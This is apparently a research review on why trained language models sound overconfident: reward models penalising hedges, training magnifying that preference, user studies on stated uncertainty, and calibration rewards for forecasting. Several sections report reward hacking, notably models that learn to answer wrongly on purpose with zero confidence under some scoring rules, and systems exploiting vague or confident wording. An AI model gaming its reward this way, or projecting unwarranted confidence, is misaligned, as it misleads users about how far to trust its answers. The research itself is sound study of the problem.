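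Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model on questions about capital cities. They paired the questions with openings such as "I think it's" and compared the average scores. Plain openings scored 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings implies that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7 per cent of the time. The raters' own choices were far less lopsided. The reward model may therefore have greatly exaggerated their preference, though the comparison is rough because a hedge seems odder in an answer about a capital city than in many other texts.

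The language models changed in the same direction. When asked to show how certain they were, early GPT and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards. The Llama 2 models with RLHF had also been trained on example answers, so it is unclear how much of their change came from the ratings.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

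Comparing answers that are identical except for their stated confidence avoids the problem that hedged answers may be worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The researchers added a line stating the answer's confidence as either a high score (7 to 10) or a low score (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10.

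The reward models consistently rated an answer higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, even when it was the worse answer of its pair. When Leng and colleagues gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they had without the scores.

Preference data rarely include numerical confidence scores, so raters probably did not teach the reward models this bias directly. The reward models may have learned to favor a confident tone and generalized that to high confidence scores.

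Leng and colleagues also asked language models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training on preference data, but most of their scores were near the top of the scale afterwards. This happened with both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, a related method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

In the researchers' own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally made answers more accurate but stated confidence less well calibrated. People who only wanted the right answer might therefore prefer the trained system, but it might be worse for anyone who had to decide when to double-check its answers.

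### Five recent reward models

The bias has not disappeared from newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that then led a public ranking. They started from an ideal order for four types of answer, from best to worst:

1. right and plain
2. right but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and plain

The Brier score gives the same order. If a plain answer is treated as a 100 per cent chance of being right and a hedged one as 70 per cent, the scores from best to worst are 0 for a plain right answer, 0.09 for a hedged right answer, 0.49 for a hedged wrong answer and 1 for a plain wrong answer.

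Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers, covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They measured a reward model's accuracy by how often it scored the right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

The table shows this drop for each reward model, along with two results from MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects. A reward model that always distinguished right answers from wrong ones and followed the ideal order would score 100 per cent in both MMLU columns.

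| Reward model | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) | MMLU: hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | MMLU: hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 30.9% | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 56.8% | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46.3% | 2.4% |

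On MMLU, three of the five reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time, and all five did so on the mathematics questions.

The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest fall in accuracy. But it was already bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had less to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the public ranking, had one of the largest falls.

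Most of these reward models favoured plain right answers over hedged ones even when they could not recognise the answer as right. The preference could be reasonable when they can. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7 per cent of the time on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and 98.6 per cent of the time where it could not. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set of general knowledge questions, where the figures were 84.6 and 23.5 per cent, which is closer to how a sensible judge would treat a hedge.

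Getting the four types of answer in the right order would not be enough to produce calibrated systems, because the gaps between the rewards also matter. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. A system with a chance q of being right expects 3q for a plain answer and

2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

for a hedged one. Hedging then pays only if q is below 50 per cent, so a system that is 70 per cent sure does better to sound certain. With Brier scores, and a hedge that claims 70 per cent, hedging pays whenever q is below 85 per cent.

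Fein and colleagues used only one hedge in these comparisons, an expression of the kind of personal doubt that people dislike in human advisers. A probability such as "there is a 70 per cent chance" might score better. They also used questions with known answers rather than forecasts, and did not train chatbots with the reward models. All five reward models are publicly available and small by commercial standards, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The developers of leading chatbots may use reward models that behave differently.

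### Vague answers and excessive hedging

Reward models sometimes favour vague answers over specific ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be vaguer and compared reward models' choices with those of human raters. For example, a specific answer about how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes might become a list of claims that exercise "supports health" and "enhances well-being". The reward models favoured vague answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

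Vague answers are hard to prove wrong and don't have to sound hesitant. If reward models penalise hedges and reward vagueness, training could teach a chatbot to avoid errors by saying little instead of admitting doubt. People might not welcome this, since Yaniv and Foster's participants often preferred a precise but wrong estimate to a vague but correct one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied length, lists, jargon and flattery. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. A reward model's low scores for hedged answers therefore don't prove that people dislike hedges as much.

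Some developers explicitly ask raters to assess calibration. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an AI rater, which under one of its prompts judges whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. Under that prompt, an answer without hedges counts as confident. Such instructions should help when the rater knows the answer, but an AI rater judging a forecast may not know the outcome.

Other developers deliberately penalise hedging, because a system can also exploit a judge that is too lenient about it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training AI systems to caption images. A caption full of words such as "possibly" and "appears" could score well while making few definite claims. The method therefore sets a limit on hedges based on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39 per cent.

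### How training can magnify a small preference

Even an accurate reward model can turn raters' slight dislike of hedges into an AI system's strong habit of avoiding them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a similar effect produces sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The same mathematics applies to hedging.

During the last stage of RLHF, developers usually want high rewards without changing the language model too much. They therefore maximise

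average reward − w × (distance from the original model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Nakamura used for how informative a forecast is. The penalty weight, w, sets how much a given change costs. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / w).

A small w makes differences in reward count for more. As an illustration, suppose that a hedged answer wins 45 per cent of comparisons with a plain answer that is otherwise just as good. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the plain answer higher by

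log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

If w is 0.1, training divides the odds of a hedged answer by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that hedged half of its answers before training would then hedge about 12 per cent of them. The result depends heavily on w:

| Penalty weight | Share hedged after training, if hedged answers win 47% of pairs | Share hedged after training, if hedged answers win 45% of pairs |
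|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 2% |

Hedged answers can have a win rate of 45 per cent even if few raters dislike hedges. If nine raters in ten don't care and choose at random, while the tenth always rejects the hedged answer, it will win 45 per cent of the time. Training on these choices with a penalty weight of 0.1 would remove most of the hedges, even though only a tenth of the raters dislike them.

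Hedging less often could make a chatbot's answers worse by the Brier score without changing how often they are right. Suppose that the chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not it hedges, and that users take a hedged answer as 70 per cent likely to be right and an unhedged one as 95 per cent likely. Cutting the share of hedged answers from 50 to 12 per cent then worsens the average Brier score from 0.241 to 0.265, past the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by saying 50 per cent every time.

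Developers can also generate several answers and use a reward model to keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half of the answers a model generates contain hedges and the answers are otherwise equal. If the reward model penalises hedging by any amount, the highest-scoring of four answers will contain a hedge only when all four do, which happens about 6 per cent of the time.

Real answers also differ in accuracy, detail and tone, and these differences can matter more than a gap of 0.20. Real training only approximates the ideal formula, and a language model that rarely hedged before this training cannot hedge much less after it. In experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

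Magnification is harmful only if the original preference is bad. If raters rewarded hedges on hard questions and penalised them on easy ones, magnifying that preference could make the system better calibrated. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested mostly penalised hedges, whether or not the models could identify the right answer.

### Whether right-or-wrong tests are to blame

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to the tests that developers use to compare AI systems, an explanation that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a chance q of being right earns q points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Guessing therefore always gives the higher expected score, even for a stranger's birthday,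 where the chance of being right is about one in 365.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular AI tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who want to top the rankings therefore have a reason to build systems that guess. The tests score AI systems on whether their answers are right or wrong, much as some people judge weather forecasters.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much such a test can hide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives these results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

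| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini answered a larger share of all questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it made almost three times as many errors. Of the questions it answered, it got 24 per cent right, compared with 46 per cent for the newer model. The comparison shows that a developer can make a system respond "I don't know" much more often, but not whether ratings, tests or something else caused the change.

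Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Either raters or right-or-wrong grading could have caused the change. The chart also shows the model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the confidence expressed in its answers. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that gives its answer to each of 50 questions a 70 per cent probability of being right, and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its replies still mislead users if they all begin with "The answer is".

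DeVilling mostly blames RLHF but offers no new measurements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists right-or-wrong grading and raters' preference for confidence as separate causes. This seems the better account, because the two causes explain different behaviour.

Right-or-wrong tests discourage "I don't know" but do not necessarily discourage hedging, because a grader that looks only for the final answer gives the same mark to "It's Canberra" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra". Kalai and colleagues say that they focus on the decision about what to say rather than on the many ways of signalling doubt. Their explanation also cannot account for reward models that score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, since a right-or-wrong test would give both zero.

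AI systems can learn to guess even without the influence of raters' preferences. Developers also train them on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one, a system will still do better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF has even reduced some false statements, making language models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

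The two pressures can also work together. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of being right about someone's birthday. It could say "I don't know", "I'm not sure, but I think it's 7 March" or "It's 7 March". On a right-or-wrong test, these replies have expected marks of 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the test rewards guessing but scores the hedged and unhedged guesses equally. Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would usually favour the unhedged guess, whether or not the date was right.

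## What users do when an AI states its uncertainty

A hedge that makes an answer less appealing to raters, who only have to choose the answer they prefer, might still lead users to look something up before deciding whether to act on the answer.

### Deciding when to rely on Marvin

Zhou and colleagues found that raters were slightly biased against hedges. They also tested how people use hedges, in a game where an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about little-known capital cities. Players gained a point if they relied on a right answer, lost one if they relied on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up later.

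In a first test without scores, 25 people saw only the openings of Marvin's replies, such as "I think it's…". They relied on Marvin nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is…". When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. People therefore treated replies without a hedge as confident. If training removes an AI system's hedges, its users may treat nearly all of its answers as certain.

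Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether Marvin had been right. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would have earned nothing overall. For the first group, Marvin always sounded certain when right and hedged when wrong. For the second, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. For the third, it hedged on five right answers in those rounds. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin always sounded certain when right and hedged when wrong for all three groups.

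| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in those rounds | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The group with the reliable Marvin made good decisions 97 per cent of the time overall, and hardly ever made a bad one after about 20 rounds. Players recovered fully from an underconfident Marvin but not from an overconfident one. Players who had seen Marvin make confident mistakes became more willing to accept its hedged answers, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

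Zhou and colleagues describe the overconfident group as relying on Marvin too much, because in the first 20 rounds these players accepted 81 per cent of the answers that sounded certain when only 66 per cent were right. But relying on an answer that has a chance q of being right earns, on average,

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points, which is more than zero whenever q is above 50 per cent. Players who could not tell which confident answers were wrong would have done best to accept them all. That would have given them good decisions in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75 per cent, and they managed 76. The clearer harm is that they still did worse than the other groups once Marvin's wording had become reliable.

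People can learn to correct for overconfidence if it is consistent. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI system had correctly named the more common colour in a display of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the system's stated confidence. With an overconfident system, participants were right 55 per cent of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87 per cent in the last ten, about as often as with a system that was not overconfident (86 per cent).

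These participants could correct the bias by trusting the system only when its confidence was above about 75 per cent, instead of 50. Marvin's players could not use such a rule, because nothing distinguished the five confident mistakes from the right answers. When higher confidence meant that the system was *less* likely to be right, 44 per cent of participants did not learn this from the dots.

Both studies gave feedback after every round. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a takeover will go through next year gets no such training.

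### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, with users' confidence after reading its explanation. The 301 participants, who got no feedback, judged answers to exam and trivia questions. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

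One measure is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The models' internal confidence scored between 75 and 78 per cent, but the confidence of users who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59 or 60. The explanations left out much of what the models' probabilities revealed about their reliability. Users also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

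The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Users' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but also with the length of the explanation, so a long explanation can undo some of the caution that a hedge creates. Users were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than in those with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Yet the long explanations made users no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users who saw them scored 54 per cent on the same measure, compared with 57 per cent for those who saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

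In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the models' internal confidence. To estimate the effect of well-placed hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, users' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that hedged this way throughout, so the study doesn't show how people would adapt to one.

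Matching the hedges did not make users' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Participants gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Participants could tell from the hedges that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know enough to find a better one, whereas Marvin's players could look the answer up.

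### Tone and missed errors

Confident wording can also discourage people from checking an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and an explanation for it. Some explanations were sound, while others skipped a step, contradicted themselves or contained invented details. The researchers varied the tone by adding words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely".

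| Tone of the explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The explanation's tone affected how many errors people reported, mostly because they reported fewer when it sounded confident. The difference in reported errors between hedged and neutral explanations could be due to chance. Tone made no clear difference to people's agreement or trust.

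The percentages in the table also seem to include the sound explanations. On average, people reported errors in 58 per cent of the flawed explanations and 15.5 per cent of the sound ones, so only a mixture of the two would produce figures as low as the table's. Some of the extra errors people reported in hedged explanations may therefore have been false alarms.

People who failed to notice an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 versus 3.23), while those who noticed it rated their trust at 1.99 on average.

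### Lower ratings and better decisions

When an AI states its uncertainty, people can think less of its answer and still make better use of it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person cannot see the pieces or the system's board. The system usually reports only that it has placed the piece, or repeats the person's vague description, so the person has little chance of spotting a mistake.

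In the study, 210 people took the place of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely each recorded move was to be right, then chose to accept it, undo it, ask the system to explain or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36 per cent of the moves were right.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The last column of the table shows the share of good decisions, estimated from the two acceptance rates. A decision was good if the participant accepted a right move or declined a wrong one.

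| What participants saw | Average rating of how likely the move was to be right (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual message | 77.6 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 67.3 | 57.1% | 78.6% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 56.1 | 36.4% | 73.7% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges where the system was unsure | 61.5 | 50.2% | 60.1% | 54% |
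| Usual message and a view of the board | 53.7 | 30.1% | 64.8% | 68% |

People accepted less than half as many wrong moves with the hedged messages in the third row as with the usual message. About half of this improvement came from the description alone. People accepted slightly fewer right moves with the hedged messages than with the description alone, but the difference could be due to chance. People who got the hedged messages did nearly as well as people who could see the board.

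These hedges were unrealistically good, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged about half of them. In the "self-hedged" version, in the fourth row, the same hedges appeared whenever the system's own estimates showed high uncertainty, which happened on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69 per cent of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64 per cent of all moves, and participants could learn very little from a hedge.

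Participants could not have known this, because the system sounded about equally unsure in both versions. They accepted correct moves 49 per cent of the time when the system hedged, compared with 87 per cent for the same moves without hedges. Overall, they made no better decisions than people who saw only the description.

The usual message got the highest ratings and led to the worst decisions. People who saw it rated the moves 77.6 on average, though only 36 per cent of the moves were right. People who saw the well-placed hedges gave lower ratings that were closer to the truth. If a developer trained the system on these ratings, it would learn to leave out the hedges and the descriptions that helped people most. The participants rated moves, whereas raters who produce preference data choose between messages. But a rater who can't check a move might easily prefer the message that makes it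 seem right.

The self-hedged messages also got lower ratings than the descriptions alone, but they didn't improve decisions, so a low rating doesn't prove that a hedge is useful. A developer could tell the two kinds of hedge apart only by knowing how the moves turned out.

The participants' choices had no effect on the game, and they lost nothing by declining a move. Someone who declined every move would have made good decisions 64 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the people who saw the well-placed hedges. The hedges would be more useful when most moves are right and each interruption wastes time.

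### Whether models hedge in the right places

A system that hedges every answer is like the forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning. Its hedges may be justified on average, but users can't tell from them which answers to check. If 60 per cent of its answers are right, users who look everything up would score zero in Marvin's game, while those who ignore the hedges would average 0.2 points per question.

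Real models' hedged answers are less accurate than their confident ones, but many of the confident answers are also wrong. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used models from 2023 and multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged answers were right 32 per cent of the time.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports a similar pattern. Models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent of the time, so users have good reason to take hedges seriously, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

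Marvin's scoring gives an idea of what such hedges are worth. The figures imply that out of 100 answers, about 56 are right and 44 wrong, with hedges on about 6 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. A user who relies on every answer scores

56 − 44 = 12,

while one who relies only on the unhedged answers scores

50 − 33 = 17.

Perfectly placed hedges would bring the score to 56.

Models can express their uncertainty better if users ask them to. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, converted models' wording into confidence scores and checked how well these separated right answers from wrong ones, using much the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues. On one set of general knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini scored 57 per cent by default and 67 per cent when the researchers told it to hedge if unsure. When they instead measured its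 confidence by how closely its repeated answers to the same question agreed, it scored 81 per cent. Agreement between the model's answers was therefore a better guide to its reliability than its hedges, even when it was told to hedge.

The same phrase can also mean different things on different questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a statement by how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted it, then averaged that confidence for each phrase. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a phrase's average from one set of questions was typically off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, and by 22 points on questions from other sets. A user who had learned how much confidence a model's "probably" reflected on one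 subject could not safely assume the same on another. Most phrases also reflected similar levels of confidence to one another.

Part of the problem is turning probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and had them choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but they did not always choose a stronger phrase for a higher probability. Giving them the exact probability, so that they only had to put it into words, did not solve the problem.

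### Showing uncertainty as numbers

Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words, but users can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. All could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

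None of the displays measurably improved the accuracy of people's final answers, which was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups. But the displays did change people's behaviour, and those who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw none (73 per cent against 67). Those who saw it for each step clicked on links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without a display. They seem to have used the display as a substitute for checking, although the researchers had not chosen the uncertainty estimates for their quality and say such estimates are often overconfident.

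People who trust an AI system less may look beyond its account of its uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. They saw the system's uncertainty as a number, sometimes with a written explanation, and could open the documents the system had used. Participants who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to use the documents.

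## Ways to reward calibrated answers

When raters cannot check an answer, their ratings do not show whether a hedge was useful. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, well-placed hedges and nearly useless ones both got lower ratings than the same messages without hedges. Developers who know the right answer can avoid this problem by scoring a chatbot's stated confidence against it instead of asking people what they prefer.

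### Paying for right answers and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give an answer and then a number for its confidence. The usual reward in such training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a Brier score from it:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

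p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets its highest expected score, p², by stating its real chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the expected score is 0.49 for stating 70 per cent and 0.40 for stating 100 per cent. Switching to an answer with a 20 per cent chance would lower the expected score to at most 0.04.

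This reward does not encourage a model to answer "I don't know". If that counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns nothing, while a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states its confidence as 30 per cent.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

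| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right answers | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was right 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed certainty every time. The combined reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a test on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with nearly the same accuracy.

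The model was better at judging its overall success rate than at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but an equally accurate model that always stated 62 per cent confidence would have scored 0.24. Its calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

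Asking for more reflection had a smaller effect. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Although the Brier score is proper, it is not enough on its own when a model chooses its own answer, because the model can give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence in it. This gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21.

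Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing, and measured the share of right answers on questions of different difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
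| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the expected reward for an honest answer to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A model that is less than 50 per cent sure then gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic score, the same is true below about 65 per cent. This explains why accuracy fell most steeply on the hard questions. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

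Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. A developer who does not know which threshold users will need can add up the quiz's points over all thresholds, as in the earlier calculation of the Brier score's value to an average user. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is exactly Damani and colleagues' combined reward, so that reward suits users with a wide range of thresholds.

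Other weights penalise small overstatements of confidence less than equally small understatements, or more. Tan and colleagues ordered several such rewards from those that should favour overconfidence to those that should favour underconfidence, and in most of their tests the models' stated confidence followed that order. A developer might choose a reward that favours underconfidence because people who played the game with Marvin recovered from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence. However, such a reward may make answers less accurate. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, the reward at the underconfident end of the order reduced accuracy on the easiest group from 53 to 33 per cent, although in theory it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

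### Training on events that have already happened

In a yes-or-no forecast, the question fixes the event, so the model can't replace it with one that is sure not to happen. This makes the Brier score alone safe as a reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used it to train the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The model received only information from before each event, and its reward depended on the outcome.

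Training improved the model's Brier score on 965 other questions from 0.186 to 0.165. About 28 per cent of the events in these questions happened, so always forecasting that frequency would have scored 0.204. The training roughly doubled the model's advantage over this constant forecast.

Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scores as training rewards. Each score penalises the same mistake by a different amount. The model trained on the logarithmic score had almost the same Brier score as the one trained on the Brier score, but a lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.057). The worst reward concentrated its penalties on errors near 50 per cent and improved the Brier score only to 0.173. This may be because most of the events were unlikely and the reward did little to distinguish a forecast of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent. The main comparison used one training run for each score,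 so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Open-ended questions, such as who will win a prize, again give models an incentive to offer a poor answer with low confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that adding a reward for accuracy made models more accurate than training on the Brier score alone, without worsening their Brier scores. Models trained with the added reward answered "Unknown" only about 4 per cent of the time.

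A good forecaster also has to find evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before its outcome was known. The 1,028 training events came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and all happened after the model's release. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher because they add up the errors over all possible outcomes of an event. The model got better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

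Ye and colleagues found that a routine training step can spoil a proper score. Developers often generate several forecasts for one question and reward those that score above the group's average, which does no harm. Many then divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 80 per cent, and the model's forecasts are all close to that. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score four times as much if the event fails to happen as it does if the event happens. That is how the score discourages exaggeration. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, and the training then pulls the model towards

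(0.8 / 0.4) / (0.8 / 0.4 + 0.2 / 1.6) ≈ 0.94,

where 0.4 and 1.6 are proportional to the standard deviations in the two cases. The pull gets stronger as the forecast approaches 100 per cent. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this step made probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was right. A developer who checked only the number of right calls would have missed the damage.

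AI systems can now produce very good probabilities. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. A chatbot that can forecast this well may still understate its uncertainty if it was trained on ratings that rewarded sounding certain.

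### Late and noisy outcomes

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists sparse and delayed rewards among the difficulties of training forecasters on live events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects a model's forecasts on open questions and rewards them once the outcomes are known. The model's forecasts generally improved over eight days of training, but this method would be very slow for questions about the next decade.

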